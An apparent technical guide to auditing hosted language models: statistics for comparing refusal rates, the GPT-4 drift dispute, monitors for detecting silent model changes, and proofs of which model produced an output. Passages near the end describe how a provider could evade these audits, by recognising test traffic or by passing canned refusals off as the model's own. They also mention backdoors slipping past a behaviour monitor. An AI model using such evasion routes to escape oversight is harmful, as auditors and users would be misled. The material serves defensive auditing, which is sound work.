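$V_{\text{prompts}}$ reflects how much the prompts differ in their true refusal rates, and $V_{\text{answers}}$ reflects how much the answers to a single prompt vary. Collecting more answers per prompt reduces only the second term. In an example where the true rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, Miller calculates that two answers per prompt cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half. No number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

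An auditor with five answers to each of 1,000 prompts should average the five answers to each prompt and calculate the standard error from the 1,000 averages, because the 5,000 answers are not independent.

Sampling more answers per prompt works better than lowering the temperature to 0. A temperature of 0 hides the variation that users see and pushes each prompt's refusal rate towards 0 or 100%. In Miller's example, this triples the variance between prompts, so the total variance is no smaller than with one answer per prompt at the normal temperature. Repeating a test at temperature 0 doesn't help much either. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cautions that its three temperature-0 runs were not independent samples, because they differed only through server noise. It recommends a paired test on its 5,000 individual items instead.

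### Using the same prompts again

A paired comparison uses the same prompts in both runs, so differences in difficulty between two sets of prompts can't affect the result. Suppose the second team had re-used the original 500 prompts and the rate had again fallen from 90% to 86%, with 30 prompts changing from refusal to compliance and 10 changing the other way. McNemar's test uses only these 40 prompts. If changes in both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.2% of the time, so the same 4-point drop is now strong evidence of a change.

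On public leaderboard data, Kotawala found that an unpaired comparison typically needed 2.15 times as many questions as a paired one. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, shows how pairing and repeated answers work together on HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions:

| Method | Smallest significant difference between two typical models |
|---|---|
| Different questions, one answer each | 11 points |
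| Different questions, many answers averaged | 8 points |
| Same questions, one answer each | 8 points |
| Same questions, many answers averaged | 2 to 4 points |

Combining the two helps so much because, once the questions are the same, most of the remaining noise usually comes from random variation in the answers.

Planning software can give the wrong sample size for a paired test. Kotawala worked through a case that needed 1,028 questions. Three of five common formulas and programs gave an unpaired figure that became 515 if the user tried to adjust it for pairing in the obvious way. Miller's often-quoted estimate that a test needs about 1,000 questions to detect a 3-point difference assumes that answers to a question don't vary. With one random answer per question, Miller's formula and example variances give nearly 3,900 questions.

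When an auditor re-uses prompts, the provider has already seen them and may have trained on them. The re-run also shows only whether the model changed on those prompts. Wang notes that if this is all the auditor wants to know, random variation in the answers is the only noise that matters. A claim about dangerous requests in general must also account for the variation that comes from the choice of prompts.

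### Why "no significant difference" is not agreement

With 20 prompts per run, almost any two models would show no significant difference. Auditors who want to claim that a re-run agrees with the original need an equivalence test. They state a margin in advance, such as 5 points, and then try to rule out any true difference as large as that. The standard method runs two one-sided tests:

1. Test whether the data rule out a true drop of 5 points or more.
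2. Test whether they rule out a true rise of 5 points or more.

If both tests succeed at the 5% level, the auditor can claim equivalence within 5 points. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin. (The interval is 90% because each test leaves 5% at one end.)

In the refusal example with new prompts, the 90% interval runs from −7.4 to −0.6 points. The interval extends beyond −5, so the test was too small to establish equivalence within 5 points. It was also too small to establish a change by the usual 5% rule.

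| Invented 90% interval, with a margin of 5 points | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| −1.5 to +2.0 | The runs agree |
| −4.0 to −1.0 | The rate fell, but by less than the margin |
| −7.4 to −0.6 | Unclear |
| −12.0 to −7.0 | The rate fell by more than the margin |

The outcome in the second row is common in large tests. *NOLLI* (2026) compared 12 models' scores on English and Korean versions of the same puzzles, with an equivalence margin of 10 points. Four models' scores differed significantly between the two languages, none by more than 4.8 points, and all 12 models passed the equivalence test.

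#### How many prompts equivalence takes

If the true rate is $p$ in both runs and each run has its own prompts, showing equivalence within a margin $d$ with 80% power takes about

$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 1.282)^2 \times 2p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

prompts per run. With a true rate of 90% and a margin of 3 points, this comes to about 1,700. With only 500 prompts per run, the auditor could not show equivalence within 3 points even if both runs gave exactly 90%, because the interval would extend 3.1 points either side of zero.

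For a paired test, the sample-size formula uses the share of prompts whose result changes between runs instead of $2p(1-p)$. If an unchanged model gives a different result on 8% of prompts, about 760 prompts are enough.

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) provides tables of sample sizes for paired equivalence tests, but the tables use 0.842 where the formula above has 1.282. When the true difference is zero, the listed sample sizes give about 60% power instead of the stated 80%, because an equivalence test can fail at either end of the interval. Auditors who use the tables need samples nearly 40% larger to reach 80% power.

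A one-sided question needs fewer prompts. A regulator may only need to know that refusals have not fallen by more than 3 points, and may not mind if they have risen. Statisticians check this with a non-inferiority test, and *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) gives a version for clustered data. In the refusal example, the test would take about 1,240 prompts per run instead of 1,700.

#### Choosing the margin

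An auditor who chooses the margin after seeing the results can make almost any two runs count as agreeing. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original, and none had a numerical margin stated in advance.

The margin should be smaller than the smallest change that would matter. *The Deterministic Horizon* tested equivalence within 5 points but also treated a 5-point effect as meaningful, and acknowledges that its result is compatible with an effect of about that size. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) justified a margin of 3 points on a 100-point scale partly by comparing it with the normal spread of scores, and also reported results for 5 and 7 points so that readers could apply their own standard. For an audit of dangerous requests, the margin should depend on the harm. A fall in refusals from 99% to 97% is only 2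 points but triples the number of dangerous answers.

An auditor who writes new prompts must also allow for the effect of wording. *Testing for LLM response differences* (2025) proposes measuring how often the model gives a certain answer under several harmless rewordings of a prompt. A new result counts as different only if it differs from every one of those rates by more than a set threshold.

#### Equal rates, different answers

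Two runs can have the same overall rate even if many individual results have changed. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals. The two scores were identical in 145 of them, but in 128 of those the models got different questions right. If a model starts refusing 20 harmless medical questions and stops refusing 20 dangerous ones, its refusal rate stays the same.

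Auditors should report how many individual results changed between the original and the re-run, and compare that number with how many change between two runs on the same day. They should count changes in the verdict rather than in the text, because Nicholson found that at a temperature of 0.7, nearly every repeat of a prompt produced a new text, even when the model ran on a local machine.

### Many comparisons at once

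If an auditor compares refusal rates in 20 independent categories and nothing has changed, there is a 64% chance that at least one difference will be significant at the 5% level. Holm's correction keeps this chance at 5% or less. The auditor sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

Correcting for multiple comparisons can change whether a close result is statistically significant. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) tested whether compressed models were less than 3 points worse than the least compressed versions. After Holm's correction, two results missed the 5% level, at $p = 0.051$.

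Testing after every batch of prompts and stopping at the first significant result causes the same problem. However, an auditor who claims that a model is equivalent in all 20 categories doesn't need the correction, since every category has to pass.

### Did GPT-4 get worse?

Statistics can show that two results differ, but not whether the test measured what the auditor thought it did. The best-known example is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Because the snapshots were separate versions of each model, nobody doubted that they differed, but people disputed how.

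The most striking result in the first version, released on 18 July, came from asking GPT-4 whether numbers were prime. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that GPT-4 correctly identified 97.6% of 500 primes in March but only 2.4% in June. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran and passed their tests also fell, from 52% to 10%. Many readers took these drops as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse.

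In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) argued that this reading confused capability with behaviour. A model may be able to do something but not do it in response to a particular prompt, and the study's results were consistent with a change in behaviour alone. They also criticised the study for testing only prime numbers, since a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. When they tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". They considered both versions equally bad at the task.

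Narayanan and Kapoor also objected to the programming test. The June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, for display in a chat window. The test ran each answer exactly as the model gave it, so these marks made correct programs fail. Narayanan and Kapoor could find such flaws quickly because the study's data were public, and they thanked the researchers for making the experiments so easy to reproduce.

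#### The revised study

On 1 August, Chen and colleagues added four tasks and made one of the existing ones more varied. The version of 31 October has these results:

| Task (number of questions) | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling primes from composites (1,000) | 84.0% | 51.1% | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| Counting "happy numbers", defined by the squares of their digits (500) | 83.6% | 35.2% | 30.6% | 48.2% |
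| Sensitive questions answered directly (100) | 21.0% | 5.0% | 2.0% | 8.0% |
| Opinion questions answered (1,506) | 97.6% | 22.1% | 94.3% | 96.7% |
| Questions that need several facts (7,405) | 1.2% | 37.8% | 22.8% | 14.0% |
| Programs that run as given (50) | 52.0% | 10.0% | 22.0% | 2.0% |
| US medical exam (340) | 86.6% | 82.1% | 54.3% | 54.7% |
| Visual puzzles (467) | 24.6% | 27.2% | 10.9% | 14.3% |

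Most of the large differences are far too big to be chance, but GPT-4's drop on the medical exam could be. Treating the two runs as independent gives a 95% interval for the change from a 10-point drop to a 1-point rise, though a paired analysis might narrow it.

The number test now had 500 primes and 500 composites, and GPT-4 still did much worse in June. The March version correctly identified 98% of the primes and 70% of the composites, which seems to contradict the finding that it almost always guessed "prime". The results probably differ because the two teams chose different composites. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, so many were even or ended in 5. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded numbers with small factors so that the model couldn't rely on such clues. The March version could apparently recognize composites with small factors but not harder ones.

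The June version had mostly stopped writing out its reasoning. Although the prompt asked it to think step by step, its average answer shrank from 638 characters in March to 4. When the prompt didn't ask for steps, GPT-4 scored 59.6% in March and 51.0% in June, so most of the gap came from how each version responded to that instruction. This is evidence that GPT-4's behaviour had changed, but not that it had lost an ability. In later slides, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) concluded that slightly different prompts were enough to bring out the capability.

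In the revision, Chen and colleagues also re-scored the programs after removing the extra text. GPT-4's success rate then rose from 52% in March to 70% in June, so the same answers showed either a collapse or an improvement, depending on the scoring. With only 50 problems, an unpaired test doesn't establish the improvement ($p \approx 0.06$). Chen and colleagues still considered the formatting a problem because the prompt had asked for code only. Their objection is fair if the re-run is meant to test whether software built on GPT-4 will break, but not if it is meant to test whether GPT-4 can still program.

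GPT-3.5 answered nearly the same number of opinion survey questions in March and June, but about 27% of its answers differed between the two months. Running the same version twice changed only 2.8% of answers for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, so randomness explains only a small part of the change.

Safety audits can make the same mistake as a primality test that uses only prime numbers. If every prompt is dangerous, a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. Adding harmless requests on similar subjects would show whether a model with a higher refusal rate has better judgement or just refuses more of everything.

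### Checks for a failed re-run

When a re-run gives a different result, an auditor can work through these checks, starting with the cheapest:

1. Calculate the interval for the difference, allowing for shared templates and the number of comparisons. If it is compatible with both agreement and a change that matters, run more prompts before looking for a cause.
2. Re-score the stored answers from both runs with the same harness and grader. Singh changed only the rule that extracts a model's final answer, and its score on a mathematics test rose from 23.2% to 56.6% without any change in the model's output.
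3. Read a sample of the answers whose result changed. Look for new formatting, cut-off text, error messages and refusals that the grader missed.
4. Compare the complete requests from both runs, including system prompts, dates, default settings and tools. Check that both teams excluded the same kinds of answers.
5. Run the test twice on the same day. If those two runs differ from each other about as much as the re-run differs from the original, random variation may be the whole explanation.
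6. Run the test on a stored open-weight model that also took the original test. If its score has moved by a similar amount, suspect the harness or the grader.
7. Try other wordings, and add cases where the opposite answer is correct. If the difference appears with only one wording, report it as a change in how the model responds to that wording.
8. If the provider still offers the original snapshot, test it again alongside the current one. If the old snapshot reproduces the old result and the new one doesn't, the difference almost certainly comes from the newer version. If both give the new result, the cause is probably the test or something in the serving stack that both snapshots share.
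9. If the original snapshot is gone, check the provider's change log and ask what changed between the two dates. Without an answer, report that the system's behaviour on this test has changed, and leave the cause open.

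## Detecting from outside that a hosted model has changed

Providers don't announce every change, so an auditor who relies on change logs may keep citing a result after the system has changed. The auditor can instead monitor the model's output by sending a fixed set of prompts, storing the answers as a reference, sending the same prompts again later, and testing whether both sets of answers could have come from the same distribution. For an open-weight model, the auditor can generate the reference from their own copy, so the test can also detect a difference that existed before monitoring began.

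Methods differ mainly in how much of each answer they use, which largely determines their cost.

### Comparing whole passages

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, had models continue 25 short extracts from Wikipedia, about ten times each, for up to 50 tokens at temperature 1. Continuations this long are rarely identical, so counting exact matches would reveal little. Instead, they measured the similarity $k$ of two continuations by counting the positions where both have the same token. Their statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

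$$\text{MMD} = \overline{k(x, x')} + \overline{k(y, y')} - 2\,\overline{k(x, y)}$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are two reference answers to a prompt, $y$ and $y'$ are two new answers to it, and the bars denote averages over all such pairs. If nothing has changed, a new answer resembles a reference answer as much as two reference answers resemble each other, and the MMD is close to zero. To check whether a larger value could be due to chance, the auditor can run a permutation test, shuffling the answers between the two sets many times and recalculating the MMD each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give an MMD at least as large as the original value.

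With ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against models that Gao and colleagues had compressed or watermarked (altered to put a hidden statistical pattern in their text). It was weak at distinguishing a 16-bit version of a model from the 32-bit original. It detected fine-tuning more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even when the training data was computer code, so the test prompts don't have to cover the subject of the change.

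Many APIs return text instead of separate tokens, so the auditor has to compare characters, which makes changes harder to detect. A character-level test detected an 8-bit version of Llama-3.1 8B only 7% of the time, barely above the 5% expected by chance. It still easily detected swaps for models from outside the Llama family.

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints from nine hosts, with each endpoint serving one of four Llama models. An endpoint failed only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit version of Meta's weights in at least half of ten repeated tests at the 1% level. Eleven endpoints failed, including all four of Perplexity's and three of Amazon Bedrock's four. Perplexity's Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

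These failures are very unlikely to be due to chance, but they don't prove that a host used the wrong weights. Perplexity's answers seemed to vary less than they should have, which a lower temperature could also cause. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The researchers disclose this in the paper, and their code and data are public.

### Tracking the probabilities of one token

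A much smaller sample is enough if the API returns logprobs, as Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) show in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. Each request contains only the letter "x" and asks for one token of output. The API returns the logprobs of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. These fluctuate slightly between identical requests because of rounding, so the auditor averages each token's logprob over several requests. The statistic is the average gap between the old and new averages, $\bar a_i$ and $\bar b_i$, over all $m$ tokens that appeared:

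$$S = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \left|\bar a_i - \bar b_i\right|$$

A permutation test again gives the p-value.

One token's logprob is enough to detect a change because training usually adjusts nearly all of a model's weights, which slightly shifts the token probabilities even for an unrelated prompt. The logprob shows this shift directly, while a sampled token shows only which candidate the software picked.

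Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five small models. The logprob tracking statistic was higher for an altered version than for an unchanged model in about 92% of random pairings. The figure was 67% for Model Equality Testing with the same number of answers per prompt, and 88% for a test based on 100 algebra questions. Logprob tracking could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. It was much less sensitive to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources and that, in one comparison, changed the weights about 3,000 times less in the first step.

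They then monitored 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models and none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details, so those changes remain unconfirmed. Nebius, one of the two that declined, added that it makes changes regularly.

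The main limitation is that many endpoints don't return logprobs. On OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers' models, only 164 of 710 reachable endpoints (23%) did. Providers can also make the method more expensive by requiring longer outputs. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models when users reached them through OpenRouter.

### Prompts on which two tokens nearly tie

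Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, get similar sensitivity without logprobs by choosing prompts for which the two most likely first tokens are almost tied. If their raw scores differ by $d$ and no other token comes close, the software picks the leader with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d/T}}$$

Suppose a small update moves $d$ from 0 to 0.1. At temperature 1, $p$ rises from 50% to 52.5%, and an auditor would need over 6,000 answers from each version to detect the change reliably. At temperature 0.1, $p$ rises to 73%, and at 0.01 to more than 99.9%. If the leader is far ahead, the same update might move $d$ from 5 to 5.1, and at a low temperature both versions would give the same answer every time. A low temperature therefore makes small updates much easier to detect, but almost only on near-tie prompts.

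Exact ties should be extremely rare, but limited numerical precision and run-to-run variation make them common enough to use. To find them, the researchers sent short random prompts three times each at temperature 0 and kept those that produced more than one answer. With 1,000 candidate prompts, they found at least one near-tie on 73% of 131 endpoints. Trying more candidates and paying for extra reasoning tokens where necessary raised this to 78%. The method fails if the model reasons before answering and the provider hides the reasoning, because the auditor can't see the first token.

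Their monitor uses five such prompts, with 50 reference answers to each and three new answers per check. After a small change, the model usually gives the same token every time. But even when the model hasn't changed, a prompt with a 50–50 split gives the same token all three times in a quarter of checks. In a 23-day trial on 53 endpoints, the researchers therefore counted only shifts that lasted at least four days, and found eight. One matched an entry in Together AI's change log, which showed that the company had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different one with 14 billion.

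#### A worked example

An auditor who wants a formal test for each prompt needs more answers. Suppose the auditor monitors 50 near-tie prompts and collects 100 answers to each before and after a suspected change. On one prompt, token A appears in 52 of the 100 earlier answers and 75 of the 100 later ones. The combined rate is 127/200, or 63.5%, so

$$z = \frac{0.75 - 0.52}{\sqrt{0.635 \times 0.365 \times \left(\frac{1}{100} + \frac{1}{100}\right)}} \approx 3.4$$

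This gives $p \approx 0.0007$. Because the auditor is testing 50 prompts, the threshold for each is 0.05/50 = 0.001. The p-value is below this threshold, so the auditor can report a change.

A common correction for small counts, though, raises $p$ to about 0.0012, just above the threshold. Collecting more new answers would help only partly, because the reference sample might have been unrepresentative and the auditor can't add to it once the old model is gone. Collecting a large reference sample at the start avoids this problem. With 100 answers on each side, a difference must be at least about 23 points to pass the corrected threshold, while 7 points is enough with 1,000.

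### Behavioural fingerprints

Near-tie prompts differ between models and may stop being near-ties after an update. Other monitors use the same prompts for every model. The Stability Monitor in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* makes 800 requests per fingerprint, each only a few tokens long, and turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then compares two fingerprints using the energy distance, which is like the MMD but uses distances instead of similarities.

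In trials on a local server, the monitor detected a new model family, a new version, different serving software and 8-bit compression at the first fingerprint after each change. It needed 18 fingerprints to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. In November 2025, it recorded no changes in Kimi K2 as served by its developer, Moonshot, but raised an alarm at nearly every fingerprint of the same model hosted by DeepInfra. DeepInfra may have been constantly switching between configurations, which would make a "change" hard to define there.

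*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a fingerprint for checking relays, companies that pass customers' requests on to other firms' models. It asks a model to pick at random from a short list of options, such as numbers, letters or colours. Models differ in how often they pick each option, so the auditor can compare the frequencies at the relay with those at a trusted endpoint. The method combines the p-values from five such questions so that one very small p-value can decide the result. It had high detection rates across 240 swaps between 16 models, including swaps within the same family.

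### Avoiding false alarms in continuous monitoring

In the worked example, the corrected threshold limits the risk of a false alarm to about 5% for all 50 prompts together, but only for a single comparison. If the auditor repeats the test every hour on an unchanged model, the expected number of false alarms is 24 × 0.05 = 1.2 a day. If the tests were independent, 71% of days would have at least one. But the tests all use the same reference sample, so an unlucky sample can cause repeated false alarms.

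The auditor could divide the significance threshold by the number of tests planned. For a year of hourly tests, the threshold would be 0.05 divided by 8,760, and a single hour's data would rarely be strong enough to meet it.

Sequential tests add up the evidence over time instead. One kind works like a series of bets. Suppose token A used to appear in exactly half of the answers to a prompt. The auditor starts with a stake of 1, multiplies it by 1.5 whenever A appears and halves it whenever another token does. If A's rate is still 50%, the average multiplier is 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1, so the auditor can't expect to make a profit. A result called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the stake $W_t$ ever reaches a high value:

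$$P\left(W_t \ge \tfrac{1}{\alpha} \text{ at any time } t\right) \le \alpha$$

An auditor who raises an alarm when the stake reaches 20 has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often the auditor checks. If A's rate has risen to 75%, the stake typically reaches 20 after about 23 answers. The auditor can use a second stake to bet on a fall in A's rate.

#### The behavioural shift test

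Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, use this approach to monitor one kind of behaviour, such as toxicity. A scoring program rates the old and new models' answers to each prompt from 0 to 1. A small neural network, $\phi$, learns from earlier prompts how the two models' scores differ and uses this to place the next bet. For old score $b$ and new score $b'$, the multiplier is

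$$\frac{1 + \phi(b) - \phi(b')}{e^{\varepsilon}}$$

The auditor chooses the tolerance $\varepsilon$. Dividing by $e^{\varepsilon}$ makes each bet slightly unfavourable, so the stake grows in the long run only if the models differ by more than the tolerance. This setting is useful when an auditor wants to ignore harmless changes, and none of the other methods described here has one.

To evaluate a test for changes in a model's behaviour, Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from Llama 3 in stages. When set to tolerate no change and given up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the least altered versions in almost 80% of runs. False alarms stayed below 5%. The test needs a reliable scoring program, which may not exist for behaviour such as deception. It can also miss a backdoor, because a backdoor causes bad behaviour only after a rare trigger.

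#### Long quiet periods

Betting tests are slow to detect a late change, because the stake usually shrinks while the model stays the same. In the token A example, the stake would typically be below one millionth after 100 answers from the unchanged model. Detecting a change at that point would take about 133 more answers instead of 23.

A standard solution is to reset the stake to 1 whenever it falls below 1. The monitor then reacts quickly whenever the model changes, but it will eventually raise a false alarm if it keeps running. Raising the threshold makes false alarms rarer but can't eliminate them. At a threshold of 10,000, false alarms are at least 10,000 answers apart on average, and detecting the rise to 75% takes about 70 answers. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats monitoring as this kind of trade-off between false alarms and delay.

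Published monitors use different safeguards against false alarms. The Stability Monitor accumulates evidence with a method related to betting. Logprob tracking raised an alarm only when its statistic was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and above a fixed minimum. That should prevent most false alarms, but without a record of known changes, nobody can tell how many real changes it missed.

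### Cost and sensitivity

| Method | New data per test | Reported cost | Smallest change detected in trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | 10 answers of up to 50 tokens to each of 25 prompts | $146 a year for one answer per prompt each hour | 8-bit compression when comparing tokens, 4-bit when comparing characters |
| Behavioural shift test | Hundreds of answers, each with a score | Not reported | More toxic answers after fine-tuning on other tasks |
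| Logprob tracking | 10 one-token answers to "x" | $0.14 a year for one answer each hour | One step of fine-tuning |
| Near-tie prompts | 3 one-token answers to each of 5 prompts | $2.20 a year for a full test each hour | One step of fine-tuning |
| Stability Monitor | 800 answers of a few tokens | Not reported | Temperature of 0.6 instead of 0.7, after 18 fingerprints |
| Relay fingerprint | 250 short answers to 5 questions | $0.003 to $0.048 per test | Another model from the same family |

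The yearly costs assume GPT-4.1's prices but don't all cover the same thing. Ten new answers per prompt every hour would cost about $1.40 a year with logprob tracking and $1,460 with Model Equality Testing. An auditor can afford to monitor hundreds of endpoints with one-token methods, so cost is no longer a good reason to leave a hosted model unmonitored.

### What an alarm leaves open

An alarm doesn't show which layer of the system changed. In December 2025, the Stability Monitor raised an alarm about the host Parasail, whose staff confirmed that they had switched to another hardware provider after a machine failed. The near-tie alarm at Together AI came from a completely different model. Miao and colleagues found that a change in settings can set off their test even when the model hasn't changed.

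The worked example has the same ambiguity. At temperature 0.1, a shift of about 0.1 in the gap between the two tokens' scores would raise token A's probability from 52% to 75%. In tests by Cooper and colleagues, moving a model to another type of GPU typically shifted such gaps by 0.06, so new hardware could explain much of the difference.

An auditor can narrow down the cause of a change by monitoring several snapshots and hosts at once. If all of a provider's snapshots change in the same hour, the most likely cause is a shared part of the serving stack. If one model changes at one host but not at others, the change is probably local to that host. OpenAI's system_fingerprint, where it is still available, can provide further evidence. The auditor usually needs the provider to confirm the cause.

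The size of a detected difference is also a poor guide to its importance. In *Ventor-QTest*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) compared a DeepSeek model at six outside hosts with DeepSeek's own API. All six differed significantly, while a second sample from DeepSeek's API did not. Yet the size of the difference had little detectable association with the hosts' accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of difficult science questions. Gao and colleagues found a moderate link on a programming test, where the MMD explained about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences. Some of the logprob alarms may have been triggered by trivial changes. In one case at the host Chutes, the reported tokens changed but their probabilities did not, probably because the host had made a superficial change to how it converted tokens to text.

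Averages can also hide occasional faults. In a separate test by Wu and colleagues of 20 long outputs from each host, DigitalOcean had the largest deviations. Its success rate on Terminal-Bench, a test of agents that work through a command line, was 82.6% on the quarter of tasks that used the model least and 13.6% on the quarter that used it most. Occasional serious faults could explain this difference, since long tasks give them more chances to occur. But long tasks may also be harder, and the gap between DigitalOcean and the comparison system did not grow steadily with task length.

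Even a real and important change may not affect the property an auditor tested. If an audit found that a model refuses 95% of requests for help with weapons, and logprob tracking raises an alarm six months later, the refusal rate could be higher, lower or the same, so the auditor has to rerun the refusal test. A cheap monitor is useful for deciding when to rerun the test, as Chauvin and colleagues suggest for logprob tracking.

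An audit result can also become outdated without triggering an alarm. A provider could loosen a filter that acts only on questions about weapons without changing the answers to "x". The auditor should therefore also repeat the audit on a fixed schedule or run a sequential test on refusals.

### Subtle and deliberate substitution

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, examined how well such tests detect a provider secretly replacing a model with a cheaper one. They trained classifiers on 10,000 answers from each version of four open-weight models. The classifiers' accuracy at telling the original models from 8-bit versions was close to the 50% expected from guessing. In earlier research, the same approach was about 98% accurate at telling different models apart and 80% accurate for different sizes of the same model.

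Asking the models to identify themselves did not help much. They usually gave their family and developer but could not reliably state their size or whether they had been compressed, and a hidden system prompt could make them give another model's name. Benchmarks are a poor substitute because compression barely changed the scores.

Cai and colleagues also tried Model Equality Testing. For smaller models, it detected 8-bit compression less than 20% of the time, even when every answer came from the compressed version. It did better on larger models, but fell to about the level of chance when only a fifth of the answers came from the compressed version. This drop is expected, because any difference in rates is then a fifth as large as with full substitution, and an auditor needs about 25 times as many answers to detect it.

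One-token methods have since made small changes much easier to detect. Miao and colleagues can estimate what share of answers came from a substitute model, but they have shown this only in simulations, which assume that the share is the same for every kind of request.

That assumption fails if the provider can recognise a test, because it could then answer test prompts with the advertised model and all other prompts with the cheaper one, and the auditor would see no difference. Secret or varied prompts make tests harder to recognise, but the provider still sees each prompt when it arrives. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a substitution by a provider that recognises audit traffic perfectly, and the same is true of every method in the table. Chauvin and colleagues argue that a provider caught treating test prompts differently would damage its reputation more than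 one that had merely failed to announce an update.

Output tests are best at catching changes that a provider failed to announce but isn't trying to hide. Cai and colleagues found logprobs more informative than text, but the provider supplies the logprobs too. To rule out deliberate substitution, an auditor needs evidence tied to individual answers, such as enough information to replay them on a trusted copy of the model.

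## Proving which model produced an output

A provider can defeat output-only tests by using the advertised model only for suspected test prompts. This no longer works if every answer must come with evidence that lets an outsider check which model produced it.

### Committing to the weights

An outsider needs a fixed set of weights to check an answer against. For an open-weight model, a downloaded copy is enough. For a closed model, the provider can publish a commitment, which is a short code computed from the weights. The code doesn't reveal the weights, but the provider can't later find different weights that match it.

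Many commitments use a Merkle tree. The provider splits the weights into pieces, hashes each piece, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains. To show later that a piece belongs to the committed weights, the provider reveals the piece and the hashes that link it to the final hash. With a million pieces, 20 hashes are enough.

A commitment doesn't show that the weights belong to the advertised model. A provider could commit to a cheap model from the start and sell it under an expensive model's name. Auditors can guard against this by collecting evidence during the audit. If the audited answers and a customer's answer a month later both match the same commitment, the same weights produced both.

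### Replaying an answer

To check whether a model produced an answer, someone who holds the weights can run the prompt and answer through it again. This is faster than generating the answer, often by three to five times according to *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), because the model can process all the tokens at once instead of one after another. With identical hardware and batch-invariant kernels, the two runs would match exactly. Otherwise, the checker has to allow for rounding differences.

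#### TOPLOC

The method that Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) present in *TOPLOC* compares activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes on the way to each token:

1. Once every 32 tokens, the provider's server takes the activations from the model's last layer and picks the 128 largest. Rounding errors mostly affect small values, so the largest ones vary least between machines.
2. The server finds a polynomial that passes through these values and sends its coefficients along with the answer. This takes 258 bytes per 32 tokens, while the full activations of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters would take 262,000.
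3. The checker runs the prompt and answer through a trusted copy of the model and compares its activations with the record.
4. A computer stores each value as an exponent, which gives its rough size, and a series of digits. The answer fails if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the digits differ too much.

In honest runs on different GPUs and software, at most 28 exponents differed. When another model had written the answer, at least 125 differed. Hidden system prompts, including a short one that told the model to always praise tacos, caused at least 67 mismatches. Ong and colleagues chose the limit of 38 mismatches after seeing the honest errors, but the gap between 28 and 67 is so wide that this hardly matters.

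The method is less reliable for small changes. Ong and colleagues found only a narrow margin between 8-bit and 16-bit versions of a model, and they think the two may be distinguishable only when both sides use the same hardware and software. The method adds little time. In a test with a 13-billion-parameter model, the record added 0.26 milliseconds per token, and a check took 81 milliseconds.

#### Why matching activations are not enough

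A match shows that the model produces these activations when it processes this text, but not that the model generated the text. A provider could have a small model write the answer, run the advertised model over it once, and send the genuine activations. That would still save money, because processing a finished text takes less compute than generating it.

This gap is particularly important for safety audits. Suppose an auditor sends a dangerous request and the provider returns a canned refusal. If the provider then runs the advertised model over the refusal, the activations will match, even if the model itself would have complied.

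#### Token-DiFR

Karvonen and colleagues' Token-DiFR checks how the provider chose each token. Many serving programs, including vLLM, make the random draw by adding a random number $g_i$ to each candidate token's raw score $z_i$ and picking the token with the highest sum:

$$\hat t = \arg\max_i \left(z_i + T g_i\right)$$

Here $T$ is the temperature. The numbers $g_i$ come from the Gumbel distribution, which makes each token win with exactly the probability the model gives it. The seed determines every $g_i$, so a checker with the same weights and seed can work out which token should have won. If the provider returned token $t$, its score is

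$$\delta = \left(z_{\hat t} + T g_{\hat t}\right) - \left(z_t + T g_t\right)$$

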